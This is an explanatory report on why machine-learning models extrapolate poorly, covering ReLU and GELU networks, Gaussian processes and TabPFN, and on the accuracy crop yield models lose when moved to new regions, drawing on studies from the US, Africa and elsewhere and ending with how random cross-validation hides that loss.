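A neural network combines many simple units. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, computes

max(0, wx + b)

which is zero on one side of a threshold and a sloping line on the other. A network with one layer of these units adds them up, each with its own weight, so its output is a chain of straight segments with a bend at each unit's threshold. Training moves the bends to wherever they reduce the error on the records. Past the last bend, nothing in the formula can change the slope.

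In the toy crop example, the network predicts 15.0 tonnes if its last segment has exactly the slope of the true curve at 22 °C. A coarser network does slightly worse: if its last segment joins the points on the curve at 20 and 22 °C, the slope is 0.64 and the prediction is 17.0 tonnes. More units and more records shorten the segments and lower the prediction towards 15.0 tonnes, but no further.

A network's last bend can lie well beyond the last record, which leaves open how soon its output becomes straight. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved a theorem about this. Take any direction **v** from the origin, the point where all inputs are zero, and move outwards along it. As the distance *t* grows,

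f((t + h)**v**) − f(t**v**) → β h

for any further step *h* > 0, where β is a constant slope that depends on the training data and the direction. The difference between the network's actual slope and β shrinks in proportion to 1/t.

The proof assumes a two-layer network trained on squared error in the neural tangent kernel regime, where the network is infinitely wide, starts from random weights with a certain scaling, and learns by gradient descent in infinitely small steps. Under those conditions, training is equivalent to kernel regression, a simpler method that mathematicians can analyse exactly. No real network meets these conditions, so Xu and colleagues also trained ordinary networks with various depths, widths, learning rates and batch sizes, and fitted straight lines to their predictions outside the training range. The fits had an R² above 0.99 every time, and the predictions usually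 became linear close to the edge of the training data.

A ReLU network can therefore match only targets that are nearly straight along each direction from the origin. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the networks failed on quadratic targets, like the toy crop, and on cosine and square-root targets. They did well on linear targets and, with suitable settings, on the sum of the inputs' absolute values, which has a corner at zero but is straight along every direction from there.

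Even when the true relationship is linear, a network needs suitable training data to extrapolate it correctly. Xu and colleagues also prove that a network in the same regime converges to the true linear rule as records accumulate, if the training data extend in every direction from the origin. Modellers usually rescale inputs so that the training average sits at zero, so the data must then include every combination of above-average and below-average values. A training set of farms that are all either cool and wet or hot and dry lacks some of these combinations. In the experiments, errors were much larger when the training data covered only some directions, for instance when one input had the same value throughout, as day length does in Minnesota. Ordinary linear regression needs only enough independent variation in the inputs to identify each slope. A network needs more evidence because it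 can also fit curves, which the data must rule out.

A ReLU network can also extrapolate some functions with corners. Rocha and colleagues note that it recovers the function |x| and extends it with practically no error, provided the corner lies inside the training range. A ReLU network can likewise represent exactly a crop yield that rises in a straight line up to some temperature and then falls in another, which is one of the three shapes that Schlenker and Roberts fitted to US counties. But if all the farms in the training data are cooler than the turning point, the network will predict that yield keeps rising. To extrapolate correctly, a model must be able to represent the true function, and its training data must be sufficient to distinguish that function from others of the same form.

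### What smooth units do

Many recent networks, including most large language models, use smooth units instead of ReLU. A popular one is the GELU, which multiplies its input *x* by the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. The result is close to *x* for large positive inputs and close to zero for large negative ones. A GELU network need not go flat on one side, even though each of its units does.

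Rocha and colleagues tested this by fitting *y = x²* on the range from −3 to 3. Their network had 64 GELU units, 34 with positive input weights and 30 with negative ones. The output of the first group grows without limit as *x* increases, and that of the second as *x* decreases, so the network's output rises without limit in both directions, with slopes of +5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left. At *x* = 200 it returned about 1,100, but the true value is 40,000. Of 15 networks with several widths and random starts, 14 behaved this way. The exception fitted poorly, and all its input weights ended up positive.

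Xu and colleagues' theorem covers only ReLU, but this measurement shows that GELU networks usually end in straight lines too. Close to the data, between 3 and 6 on either side, the GELU network followed the parabola more closely than a ReLU network did. For the toy crop, this suggests that a GELU network's predictions would probably keep rising past 22 °C, though their slope far from the data need not be 0.48.

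A network of sigmoid units levels off on both sides, as each unit does, but not necessarily at the last recorded value. The sigmoid network that Rocha and colleagues trained on the same parabola levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although the target is 9 at the edge of the training range. The data determined the curve inside that range, but the height of each plateau depended on which units happened to be active at that end.

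A network can extrapolate well when its units resemble the function it is learning. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, a network with tanh units, which level off at extreme inputs, extrapolated a tanh-shaped target when the training range was wide enough. A two-layer network whose units square their inputs extrapolated a quadratic, but a four-layer one did not, because repeated squaring produces higher powers.

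The same principle appears in a test on plant growth in *Limitations of Machine Learning Models in Extrapolating to a Changing Climate* (Reimers, ElGhawi and colleagues, 2025). The test used a formula for the carbon that plants take up, in which the effects of cold, dry air and dry soil level off in extreme weather. Four researchers each built a model to imitate the formula, without knowing which input was which. One model was linear and three were neural networks. All four did well in similar climates on other continents, but three had virtually no skill in a warmer future climate. The best was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which is designed for sequences. Its output has a built-in maximum, so it has to level off. Most of the models had not learned the levelling-off from the data. This is a short conference abstract about one simulated system, and the LSTM's memory of past weather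 may also have helped.

Some networks' predictions drift towards a constant as the inputs become less like the training data, instead of running off or holding their last value. Rocha and colleagues cite work by Kang and colleagues that reports this for networks with high-dimensional inputs, such as images. The constant is close to the single prediction that would have minimised the training error, which for the toy crop and squared error is the average yield, 5.7 tonnes. Rocha and colleagues therefore limit their claim about runaway predictions to networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation layers (layers that rescale the signals inside a network). A crop network that reads satellite images may well have such layers, so the toy network's 15 tonnes is a poor guide to what it will predict.

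### A Gaussian process returns to its mean

A Gaussian process starts from two choices that the modeller makes before seeing the yields. The mean function *m(x)* is the prediction in the absence of any records. The kernel *k(x, x′)* states how closely the yields at two temperatures should go together. The prediction for a new farm is then

m(x) + Σ wᵢ k(x, xᵢ)

where the sum runs over the training farms and the weights *wᵢ* make the curve pass through, or near, their yields. A common kernel is

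k(x, x′) = exp( −(x − x′)² / 2ℓ² )

The length scale ℓ controls how fast the similarity fades with distance. With ℓ = 1 °C, the similarity is 0.61 for two farms one degree apart and 0.01 for two farms three degrees apart. The farm at 34 °C is twelve degrees from its nearest neighbour, so their similarity is about 5 × 10⁻³². The sum is effectively zero, which leaves only the mean. In the toy example the mean is a constant equal to the average training yield, so the prediction is 5.7 tonnes.

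Different choices of length scale, mean and kernel give different predictions from the same records. With ℓ = 10 °C, the similarity between points twelve degrees apart is still 0.49, and the curve continues for some way before it turns back to the mean. Software often picks the length scale that makes the records most probable, and for such a smooth curve it would probably pick a long one. If the modeller uses the fitted straight line as the mean and keeps the short length scale, the process returns to the line and predicts 23.6 tonnes. With the kernel (1 + xx′)² and a constant mean, every curve the process can produce is a quadratic, and it predicts 3.5 tonnes.

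Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *TabPFN*, ran a version of this test. They took 11 or 31 evenly spaced points between −1 and 1 from simple functions, including a straight line, a parabola and a step, added a little noise, and asked for predictions out to ±4.5. Outside the data, the Gaussian process's predictions quickly went to zero, its prior mean. The software could select from several kernels, but all were local or repeating, so none could continue a line or a parabola indefinitely. A Gaussian process with a linear kernel would have continued the line, so the result is specific to the kernels used.

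### Foundation models for tables

The other model in that comparison, TabPFN, is one of a newer family called tabular foundation models. Its developers trained a network on about 130 million artificial datasets. The user gives it a whole table of training records together with the new cases, and it returns predictions without further training. Crop forecasters have begun to use it. *From Rows to Yields* (2025) applied it, alongside Gaussian processes and other methods, to provincial maize and soybean yields.

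Nobody specifies a mean or a kernel for TabPFN. Its assumptions come from the artificial datasets it was trained on, and it takes experiments to find out what they imply outside the data. Zhang and colleagues found that version 2's predictions stayed close to the last recorded value, so it would probably predict about 9 tonnes for the toy crop, like the tree.

Hoo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *From Tables to Time*, found the same limit when they used TabPFN version 2 to forecast time series. Given 800 points of a series, the model predicted the next 200. It continued seasonal cycles very well but did not extend straight-line or exponential trends past the range of values it had been given. Hoo and colleagues trace this to the model's training, in which the developers split each artificial dataset at random into records to show and records to predict. The values to predict usually lay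 within the range of those shown, so training rarely required the network to predict beyond that range.

In a later version, Cheng and colleagues turned 100 school arithmetic problems into tables, in which a short program calculates the outcome from the inputs. They sorted each table by outcome, trained models on the lower 80% of a sample (102 rows) and tested them on the rest. Nearly all the test outcomes were higher than any in training.

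| Model | Median R² above the training range |
|---|---|
| Symbolic regression | 1.00 |
| Quadratic formula | 0.94 |
| TabPFN version 2.5 | 0.76 |
| Straight-line regression | −0.76 |
| TabPFN version 2 | −1.34 |
| Always predicting the training maximum | −1.67 |
| Three neural networks and related models | −1.18 to −4.35 |
| Four tree ensembles | −3.35 to −5.22 |

Symbolic regression searches through formulas made of basic operations such as addition and multiplication, and here it usually found the rule. TabPFN 2.5 followed the trend without finding the rule. When rounded to whole numbers, its answers were right for 8% of the test rows, compared with 76% for symbolic regression.

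This is good evidence that TabPFN's behaviour outside its training range has changed between versions, but it applies only partly to a hotter farm, because in 82% of the test rows every main input was still within its training range and only the outcome was new. The formulas also had an advantage, because school arithmetic consists mostly of sums and products. In addition, Cheng and colleagues gave the formulas only the main inputs, while the other models also received dozens of derived columns. On tables made from competition mathematics, where short formulas rarely fit, symbolic regression got only 16% of the answers right and the quadratic 13%.

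Other recent tests measure how well these models predict for new groups of cases, a broader question than whether they continue a curve. In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine of them on three yes-or-no prediction tasks. In one, the models predicted voter turnout in the American South from data on voters elsewhere in the country. The score was the chance that a model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. It fell by 0.003 to 0.060, depending on the kind of shift, and the authors conclude that such models have no inherent robustness.

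Prior Labs' own report on its newest model, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), ranks the model first overall on a varied set of tables. Carefully tuned conventional networks were still ahead on the tables that test a model on an unseen group, such as a new country or hospital, though TabPFN-3.5 matched the best of them on tables of up to 100,000 rows. Prior Labs had tuned the artificial training data towards grouped tables, among other kinds. Because developers are still changing the assumptions built into these models, a result for one version may not hold for the next.

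### Why more records don't settle it

Enough good records between 14 and 22 °C would rule out the straight line for the toy crop, because a plot of its errors would show that it runs 0.4 tonnes too low in the middle of the range and 0.9 too high at both ends. With more records, the other three models can match the true curve inside the range as closely as needed, because the tree can use narrower groups, the network shorter segments and the Gaussian process closer neighbours. But their predictions at 34 °C then settle at 9.3, 15.0 and 5.7 tonnes respectively, and none approaches the true yield of 3.5.

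Cheng and colleagues similarly found that raising the sample from 128 rows to 2,048 increased TabPFN 2.5's share of exact answers by 22.5 percentage points on randomly chosen test rows. On rows above the training range, the share rose by 0.4 points, which is indistinguishable from no change.

The records don't show that the quadratic is right either. A second crop's yield might follow the same curve up to 25 °C but then fall one and a half times as steeply, with 0.12 in place of 0.08. At 34 °C it would yield 10 − 0.12 × 81, or 0.3 tonnes, far below the quadratic's prediction of 3.5. A third crop's yield might follow the curve up to 22 °C and then stay at 9.3 tonnes because something other than warmth limits it. The tree's prediction for that crop would be right to within 0.3 tonnes. All three crops produce identical training records, so no method of fitting those records can tell them apart,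 and the prediction at 34 °C depends on the form the modeller assumed.

Even a model with the correct form extrapolates unreliably when the records are noisy. If 100 farms spread evenly over the range had yields that scattered around the true curve by half a tonne, the quadratic's prediction at 34 °C would typically miss by about 2.7 tonnes, because small errors in the fitted curvature grow with distance from the data. An agronomist who knows from heat experiments that growth peaks and then declines can reject the straight line, the network and the tree for this farm, but needs measurements from beyond the peak to estimate how steep the decline is.

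## How large are the errors when crop models are moved to new regions?

Researchers can measure how much accuracy a crop model loses in a new region by training it only on data from other regions, then comparing its predictions with the new region's actual yields. The loss ranges from small to so large that using a single average yield for every prediction would be more accurate.

### Reading an error matrix

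In *A Systematic Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Crop Yield Prediction*, Chakravarty (2026) used maize and soybean yields from more than 1,200 US counties. The US Department of Agriculture groups these counties into seven farm regions by climate, soil and terrain. For each region, Chakravarty trained a model on the harvests of 2017 to 2021 and used it to predict the 2022 harvest in all seven.

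The study compared two neural networks. The GNN-RNN uses several years of weather data and passes information between neighbouring counties. The MMST-ViT uses satellite images as well as weather. For each network and crop, the result is a grid of 49 errors. The grid below shows the GNN-RNN's RMSE on maize, rounded to whole bushels per acre. Each row is a training region, and the columns are the test regions in the same order.

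| Trained in | EU | HL | MP | NGP | NC | PG | SS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Uplands (EU) | **27** | 39 | 44 | 33 | 22 | 97 | 42 |
| Heartland (HL) | 33 | **23** | 32 | 32 | 34 | 56 | 50 |
| Mississippi Portal (MP) | 41 | 23 | **31** | 31 | 37 | 53 | 39 |
| Northern Great Plains (NGP) | 34 | 26 | 34 | **22** | 58 | 51 | 45 |
| Northern Crescent (NC) | 40 | 42 | 31 | 35 | **24** | 92 | 52 |
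| Prairie Gateway (PG) | 48 | 33 | 42 | 42 | 52 | **43** | 45 |
| Southern Seaboard (SS) | 42 | 30 | 39 | 41 | 32 | 53 | **25** |

The bold figures on the diagonal are for models tested in the region where they were trained, so only the year was new. The figures within a column all refer to the same harvest, so comparing them shows how much error a move adds. In the Prairie Gateway, the local model's error is 43 bushels per acre. The error of the model from the Eastern Uplands, the hilly country around the Appalachians and the Ozarks, is 97, or about 6.1 tonnes per hectare. As with the Northern Crescent model in the first section, the fair comparison is with the local model's 43, not with the Eastern Uplands model's error of 27 in its own region.

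Averages over the four grids show how much accuracy the networks lost.

| Network and crop | Average RMSE at home | Average RMSE after a move | Moves that beat the local model (of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNN-RNN, maize | 27.8 | 42.4 | 2 |
| GNN-RNN, soybean | 7.4 | 12.7 | 1 |
| MMST-ViT, maize | 37.2 | 48.0 | 9 |
| MMST-ViT, soybean | 12.2 | 15.6 | 10 |

Moving the GNN-RNN to new regions raised its average error by about half on maize and by 72% on soybean. The MMST-ViT's error rose by just under 30% on both crops, but this increase was smaller mainly because the model was less accurate to begin with, and it was still the less accurate of the two after the move. Some of this weakness may come from Chakravarty's implementation, which missed maize yields by 17.6 bushels in the four states that the model's developers had used, compared with the 10.0 they had reported.

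### Moves that matched local training

The 19 cases in which an MMST-ViT trained elsewhere beat the local one reflect weak local models more than good transfer. The MMST-ViT trained in the Northern Crescent missed that region's soybean yields by 14.5 bushels, and five of the six trained elsewhere did better. A GNN-RNN trained in the Northern Crescent missed by only 7.3 bushels.

The three cases in which a GNN-RNN trained elsewhere had a lower error than the local one are more informative, because its local models were better. For maize, training in the Eastern Uplands gave an error of 22.3 bushels in the Northern Crescent, against 24.4 for the local model. Training in the Northern Crescent gave 30.6 in the Mississippi Portal, the lower Mississippi valley, against 31.0. For soybean, training in the Southern Seaboard gave 11.2 in the Prairie Gateway, against 11.7. (The paper's text reverses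 the first move, giving it as Northern Crescent to Eastern Uplands, but the grid has an error of 40 for that direction.) The margins are small and come from a single harvest, so it is safer to say the three transferred models matched the local ones than that they beat them.

Of the seven models, the Eastern Uplands model gave the best maize predictions for the Northern Crescent and the worst for the Prairie Gateway. A model's accuracy in one new region can therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy in another.

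Chakravarty also trained models on three regions together and tested them in a fourth. On maize, the GNN-RNN's error was 3% higher than the local model's in the Eastern Uplands, 22% higher in the Heartland and 48% higher in the Northern Great Plains. Pooling regions did not always help. In the Heartland, the pooled model's error was 27.8 bushels, compared with 25.8 for a model trained only in the Northern Great Plains, one of the three source regions. A single-region model also beat the pooled model on soybean in the Heartland and on both crops in the Northern Great Plains, though a forecaster would not have known in advance which region to choose. The Prairie Gateway supplied training data in all three scenarios and was never the target, so these results leave out the hardest case.

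### Why some moves look lopsided

On soybean, the GNN-RNN trained in the Heartland had an error of 19.3 bushels in the Prairie Gateway. When it was trained in the Prairie Gateway and tested in the Heartland, the error was 11.4 bushels. Chakravarty describes such pairs as asymmetric transfer. The difference might mean that what the model learns in the Prairie Gateway carries over better.

The local models suggest otherwise. The Prairie Gateway's own model missed by 11.7 bushels and the Heartland's by 6.2, so moving raised the error by 65% in the first direction and by 86% in the reverse. Soybean yields also vary more in the Prairie Gateway. The RMSE and R² figures that Chakravarty reports for held-out regions imply a standard deviation of about 16.2 bushels there and 8.5 in the Heartland. The two moves then have an R² of roughly

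Heartland to Prairie Gateway: 1 − (19.3 / 16.2)² = −0.42

Prairie Gateway to Heartland: 1 − (11.4 / 8.5)² = −0.80

In both moves, the transferred model's error is larger than the error from simply predicting the target region's average yield, and the move with the smaller error in bushels exceeds that baseline by more. Much of the asymmetry in this pair comes from how widely yields vary in each target region. Some asymmetry remains elsewhere. On maize, the Eastern Uplands model had 2.3 times the local model's error in the Prairie Gateway, while the Prairie Gateway model had 1.8 times the local model's error in the Eastern Uplands.

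### What makes the Prairie Gateway difficult?

Chakravarty offers several explanations. The region is hot and semi-arid, with drier air than in the regions that supplied much of the training data. Many farms irrigate, but the weather inputs don't include irrigation. Crops, soils and elevations vary widely within the region, its yield records are sparser and noisier, and heat often coincides with drought. The satellite data also lack the "red-edge" bands, which help detect stressed plants early. These explanations are all plausible, but the study didn't test any of them.

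The grids give some indirect evidence. Sparse records and a mixed landscape would make every model less accurate in the Prairie Gateway, including the local one. They could therefore explain the local model's error of 43 bushels on maize, but not why the Eastern Uplands model's error was more than twice as large. A lack of dry farms in the training data can't be the whole explanation either. The Northern Great Plains are also fairly dry, but the soybean model trained there missed by 23.4 bushels in the Prairie Gateway, compared with 11.2 for the model trained in the humid Southern Seaboard.

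The worst source region also depends on the network. When predicting maize yields in the Prairie Gateway, the model trained in the Heartland missed by 56 bushels with the GNN-RNN and 90 with the MMST-ViT, while the model trained in the Eastern Uplands missed by 97 with the GNN-RNN and 59 with the MMST-ViT. The error therefore depends on how each network extrapolates as well as on how the two regions differ.

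A much simpler model did better in the Prairie Gateway, the hardest region. Chakravarty trained soybean models on the other six regions and tested them there. Seven versions of the GNN-RNN had errors of 23.1 to 25.3 bushels, while a lasso, a linear regression that shrinks weak effects to zero, had an error of 17.0. The networks' extra flexibility seems to have hurt their predictions in this region, although the lasso's R² was still negative, at −0.11. The lasso did far worse than the networks in the Heartland, with an error of 15.9 bushels against about 8, so it is not a better choice in general.

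The paper also credits the links between neighbouring counties with improving the GNN-RNN's performance in new regions, but its soybean results are mixed. In four of the seven regions, the model without these links had a lower error than the four-layer version that Chakravarty chose for later tests. In the Prairie Gateway, the error was 19.4 without the links and 25.0 with them.

A soybean model trained only on the Southern Seaboard had an error of 11.2 bushels in the Prairie Gateway, but adding five other regions to the training data more than doubled the error. The network may have learned relationships from the added regions that don't hold in the Prairie Gateway. The lower error from the single-region model may also have been luck, since it comes from one harvest, so this result particularly needs to be replicated.

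### When a model loses the local average

In the African study introduced in the first section, Adjei tested models moved between countries, using 6,404 maize records from Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, Rwanda and Tanzania for 2017 to 2022. Adjei combined three sets of inputs with three methods (a linear model, a random forest and XGBoost) to make nine models, and tested each in two ways. One test held out a random fifth of the pooled records at a time, and the other held out a whole country.

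| Inputs | R², random test | R², country left out |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite bands, vegetation indices and rainfall | 0.19 to 0.29 | −0.09 to −0.07 |
| Prithvi-EO features | 0.18 to 0.30 | −0.07 to −0.03 |
| ViT-Base features | 0.17 to 0.22 | about −0.04 |

The change is smaller when measured in kilograms. The models' RMSEs were between 1,527 and 1,664 kg per hectare in the random test, and leaving a country out of the training data raised them by 12 to 23%.

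The random test that Adjei calls "within-country" pools all five countries, so a model can score well by identifying which country a field is in. Average yields run from 1,256 kg per hectare in Nigeria to 3,993 in Rwanda. The published means and standard deviations imply that predicting the country's average for every field would give an R² of about 0.27. Only four of the nine models beat this, and the best reached 0.30. The positive scores are therefore weak evidence that the models can distinguish good fields from bad ones within a country. When a country is left out of training, much of the drop in scores may come from the models no longer having its average yield.

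A constant prediction can never have an R² above zero, and it scores zero only if it equals the test country's own average. Adjei reports that a baseline predicting the average of the other countries has a negative R² in every country, and takes this to confirm that the yield distributions differ. The size of the score is more useful than its sign, though. It was −0.14 for Tanzania, whose average is close to that of the other countries, and −2.12 for Nigeria.

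The gap in R² between the two tests ranges from 0.216 to 0.384 in the paper's text, but from 0.205 to 0.362 in its tables. The 0.384 is for the linear model with satellite bands, whose scores of 0.191 and −0.093 differ by only 0.284. With the corrected figures, linear models still have consistently smaller gaps than tree-based ones, as stated in the text, although they also had less accuracy to lose.

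Adjei concludes that the main obstacle is the difference in yield levels between countries. The results are consistent with this: Kenya and Tanzania, which have almost identical yield distributions, were the easiest to predict, while Rwanda, which has the highest average yield, had errors above 2,100 kg per hectare with every model. Nigeria's district-level data can't be the only problem, because the models based on satellite bands still scored between −0.28 and −0.14 when Nigeria was excluded. The difference in yield levels itself needs explaining. Fertiliser, crop varieties and soils are likely causes, and the models had no data on any of them.

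### Do detailed farm records help?

Silva, van Heerwaarden and colleagues (2023), in *Big data, small explanatory and predictive power*, had much of the information that Adjei's models lacked. Led by a researcher at CIMMYT, the International Maize and Wheat Improvement Center, they gathered 10,940 records, each for one field in one year, covering wheat and maize in Ethiopia, rice in the Philippines, and wheat and barley in the Netherlands. Their 87 variables described weather, soil and farming practice, including seed rates and fertiliser use.

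Silva and colleagues fitted random forests separately for each crop and country. The forests explained at most 65% of the variation in Dutch cereal yields and less than 45% in Ethiopia and the Philippines. When the forests were tested on regions or years absent from the training data, R² fell considerably for most combinations of crop and country. For Dutch wheat, the result depended on which variables the forest used. The researchers conclude that such data can explain some of the variation between farms but can't predict it across time and space.

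Detailed records are therefore not enough by themselves to make a model work in a new region, although the study doesn't rule out that management data help. In Ethiopia, management was among the most important influences on yield. Measurement problems may hide some of its effect, since farmers reported their own yields and the team had only district averages for Ethiopian sowing dates. The forests also used GPS coordinates as inputs. A forest can use these to learn that yields are high in one part of a country, which improves its accuracy within that country but doesn't help it predict yields in areas outside its training data.

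All these tests were done within one country. Ethiopian wheat averaged 1.8 tonnes per hectare and Dutch wheat 7.2 to 8.7, depending on the year. A model trained on Dutch wheat would overpredict Ethiopian yields by about 6 tonnes per hectare unless its inputs accounted for the difference.

### Do pretrained satellite features travel better?

A foundation model for satellite images condenses each scene into a list of numbers, called features, which a simpler model can use to predict yield. Because the foundation model was trained on many landscapes, its features might describe crops in a way that holds in every region.

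Adjei found no sign of this with Prithvi-EO, a model from IBM and NASA that turns an image into 768 numbers. Its features did about as well as ordinary satellite bands, and so did those of ViT-Base, a model trained on everyday photographs. The differences are too small to rank the three, because overall scores differed by less than 0.07 between sets of inputs, while any one model's scores varied between countries with a standard deviation of 0.32 to 0.70. The test was also hard for Prithvi-EO, which works best with a sequence of images, because Adjei gave it a single composite for each season and did not train it further on African data.

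In *Harvesting AlphaEarth*, Ma, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with AlphaEarth Foundations, a Google DeepMind model that describes every 10-metre square of land with 64 numbers a year, drawn from satellite images, radar, climate, elevation and other sources. The comparison models used ordinary features, mainly seasonal changes in greenness and reflected light, plus monthly warmth and rainfall. Ma and colleagues averaged both kinds of features over US counties and trained random forests on yields from 2017 to 2024.

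When groups of counties were held out by state and year, the two sets of features did about equally well, with an R² of 0.75 to 0.79 for maize and soybean. Their performance differed when the models were moved between the eastern and western halves of the Corn Belt, and then to Argentina.

| Move | Crop | R², AlphaEarth features | R², ordinary features |
|---|---|---|---|
| East to west | Maize | 0.02 | 0.66 |
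| West to east | Maize | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| East to west | Soybean | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| West to east | Soybean | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| United States to Argentina | Soybean | −2.13 | 0.27 |

In Argentina, the random forest's RMSE was 1.42 tonnes per hectare with AlphaEarth features and 0.68 with ordinary ones. (Ma and colleagues also tried XGBoost, but its printed RMSEs for AlphaEarth don't match its R² values and appear to be shifted by one row.) Even the random forest with ordinary features had limited success, with an R² of 0.27 across six harvests together and between −0.29 and 0.30 within single years. It probably picked up differences between good and bad years more than differences between counties.

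AlphaEarth's features did slightly better than ordinary features when the researchers held out one year at a time. The random forests scored 0.77 with AlphaEarth and 0.76 with ordinary features on maize, and 0.74 and 0.71 on soybean. A user who had tested only on new years would have chosen AlphaEarth's features, which failed in Argentina.

Ma and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failure. AlphaEarth learned partly by reconstructing elevation and gravity, which hardly change over time and can identify a location. It also learned from Wikipedia articles about particular places. A model trained on such features may learn that one kind of location has high yields, much as a random forest can with GPS coordinates. The features of the eastern and western counties overlap little when plotted, which fits this idea, but nobody has tested it by retraining AlphaEarth without elevation, gravity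 or text. The calendar may also matter, because Argentine soybeans grow from about November to April, so the features for one calendar year can mix the end of one crop with the start of the next.

AlphaEarth's disadvantage was less consistent in other tasks. In estimating how much of a county's cropland had little or no ploughing, it did better than ordinary features when models were moved from west to east (0.43 against 0.21) but worse in the other direction (−0.35 against 0.11). When detecting cover crops, which farmers grow between main crops to protect the soil, models using either set of features classified more than 80% of fields correctly when moved from east to west, but only about half when moved from west to east.

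### Can a plant model fail in a familiar climate?

In the yield experiments, climate, farming and data collection all changed together. Matsui (2026), in *Assessing the Transferability of Species Distribution Models*, looked more closely at climate, although with models that predict where a plant can live, not how much it yields. The study covered three weeds that have spread between continents: the woodsorrel *Oxalis latifolia*, the crabgrass *Digitaria sanguinalis* and the pigweed *Amaranthus retroflexus*. The models used eight climate variables and records of where people had found each plant. Matsui trained them on the native region, alone or together with invaded regions, and made 56 predictions for regions left out of training.

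The score is the chance that a model ranks a place with a record of the plant above a place without one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On randomly held-out records from the training regions, every model scored between 0.80 and 0.89. In the new regions, scores ranged from 0.53 to 0.95, and the two sets of scores were almost uncorrelated (0.12).

The choice of training regions made a large difference. Of the ten combinations of species and target region, nine scored at least 0.80 with the best training data, and three scored below 0.70 with the worst. Good predictions for a new continent were therefore usually possible, but the random test could not identify the models that would make them.

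Matsui also checked whether the models failed because the target region had climates that were missing from the training data. For the woodsorrel and the pigweed, scores ranged from 0.53 to 0.94 but were not lower where more of the target region had a novel climate. One would expect this if the relation between climate and the plant's presence had changed, for example because of different competitors or land use. Uneven record-keeping could produce the same pattern, since a place without a record may be one where nobody looked.

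Testing a model in one new region may be a better guide to how it will perform in another. Matsui compared each model's scores in pairs of new regions and found correlations of 0.43 to 0.83, depending on the type of score. These correlations are inflated because the calculation matched the higher score in each pair with the lower one, which produces a correlation of nearly 0.5 even between unrelated numbers drawn from a bell curve. The 0.43 is therefore no evidence of a link, but the 0.83 probably does reflect one. It comes from a score that measures how closely a model's map agrees with the map from a model trained in the target region.

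### What separates the moves that worked?

Crop models seem to transfer better between regions with similar yields, such as Kenya and Tanzania, partly because a model that predicts roughly its training average will then be roughly right. It also helps if the inputs mean the same thing in both places. A measure of leaf greenness describes a growing crop in both Iowa and Argentina, but a feature that partly encodes location has no useful meaning in a place the model has never seen.

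Broader training data help in some cases. Ma and colleagues suggest that AlphaEarth's features transferred better from west to east because the western half has more states and so more varied examples. But Chakravarty's pooled models were often worse than a model trained on one well-chosen region. Distance and a general impression of the climate are also unreliable predictors of how well a model will transfer. The Southern Seaboard's soybean model, when applied to the Prairie Gateway, is an example.

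These patterns appear across finished experiments, and no study changed one factor while holding the others fixed. An experiment could, for instance, correct the model's average yield prediction in the target region and then measure the remaining error. This would show whether the model is wrong only about the average yield or also about the effects of weather.

The evidence also covers few crops and places. Yield models have been moved between farm regions or countries only for maize and soybean, mostly within the United States. Silva and colleagues add wheat, barley and rice, but only within single countries. *Evaluating AlphaEarth Embeddings for Crop Mapping* (2026) transfers AlphaEarth's features between continents, but to identify crops rather than predict yields. None of the studies covers potatoes, cassava or fruit trees, and Chakravarty's grids depend on a single year's weather.

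The error of 1.42 tonnes per hectare comes from a fairly mild change in climate, since the soybean regions of the United States and Argentina are largely temperate. None of these yield experiments moved a model from a temperate country to the lowland tropics, where day length, winter cold and pests would all change.

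## Why do the usual accuracy tests give no warning?

A model that fails in a new region has usually passed an accuracy test. The most common test is random cross-validation. A developer shuffles the records, splits them into, say, ten equal groups called folds, trains the model on nine and measures its errors on the tenth. The developer repeats this until every fold has been the test set once, then combines the errors into one score.

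The usual tests look strict because they never test a model on records it was trained on. They give a fair estimate of accuracy for new records that arise in the same way as the old ones. Records from fields in another climate arise differently, so the score doesn't measure how accurate the model is there.

### Near-copies in the training data

Two wheat fields a kilometre apart usually have the same weather and similar soil and farming practices. If one is in the test fold, the other is probably in the training set, and a flexible model can predict the first field's yield by reproducing the second's. Statisticians call this similarity between neighbours spatial autocorrelation.

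An extreme case comes from *Crop Yield Prediction for Punjab, Pakistan* (2026). Its table has 414 rows, made up of nine copies of each of 46 combinations of crop and year. With five random folds, the chance that a row's eight other copies all land in its fold is less than one in 300,000, so the training data almost always contain a copy of each test row, including its answer. The study then kept all the copies from each year together and tested on one withheld year at a time.

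| Model | R², random folds | R², one year withheld |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.994 | −0.204 |
| Random forest | 0.965 | −0.063 |
| Support vector regression | 0.359 | 0.255 |

XGBoost's typical error rose almost fourteenfold, and the ranking of the three models reversed. Support vector regression, which here fits a smooth curve and so can't easily memorise single records, did by far the worst in the random test but the best on the withheld years. Anyone who chose between the three using the random test would have picked the one that did worst on the withheld years.

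Answers can also leak through a table's columns. Yield tables often include last year's yield as an input, so if a random split puts 2015 in the test set and 2016 in the training set, the 2016 record contains the 2015 yield. *Can Machine Learning Forecast Rice Yields in Data-Constrained Settings?* (2026), a study of Sierra Leone, describes this problem and a second one, in which an input is nearly the same as the outcome. For example, in a country that grows mostly rice, the national "cereals" figures are almost the same as the rice figures.

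### A model that only memorises averages

An invented example shows how high a useless model can score. The data cover 100 fields in each of four regions. The regions' average yields are 3, 5, 7 and 9 tonnes per hectare, and yields within each region have a standard deviation of 1 tonne per hectare. The model has not learned how heat or water affects yield. It identifies a field's region, perhaps from a soil code or the altitude, and predicts that region's average.

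In a random test, about 90 of each region's 100 fields stay in the training set, so the model has the regional averages almost exactly right. Only the scatter is left, and the RMSE is about 1 tonne. The variance of all the yields is 5 from the differences between regions plus 1 from the scatter, so

R² = 1 − 1/6 = 0.83

Now the developer withholds a whole region. The model has no average for that region, so suppose it uses the average of the other three.

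| Region withheld | True average (t/ha) | Prediction (t/ha) | RMSE (t/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 7.0 | 4.1 |
| B | 5 | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| C | 7 | 5.7 | 1.7 |
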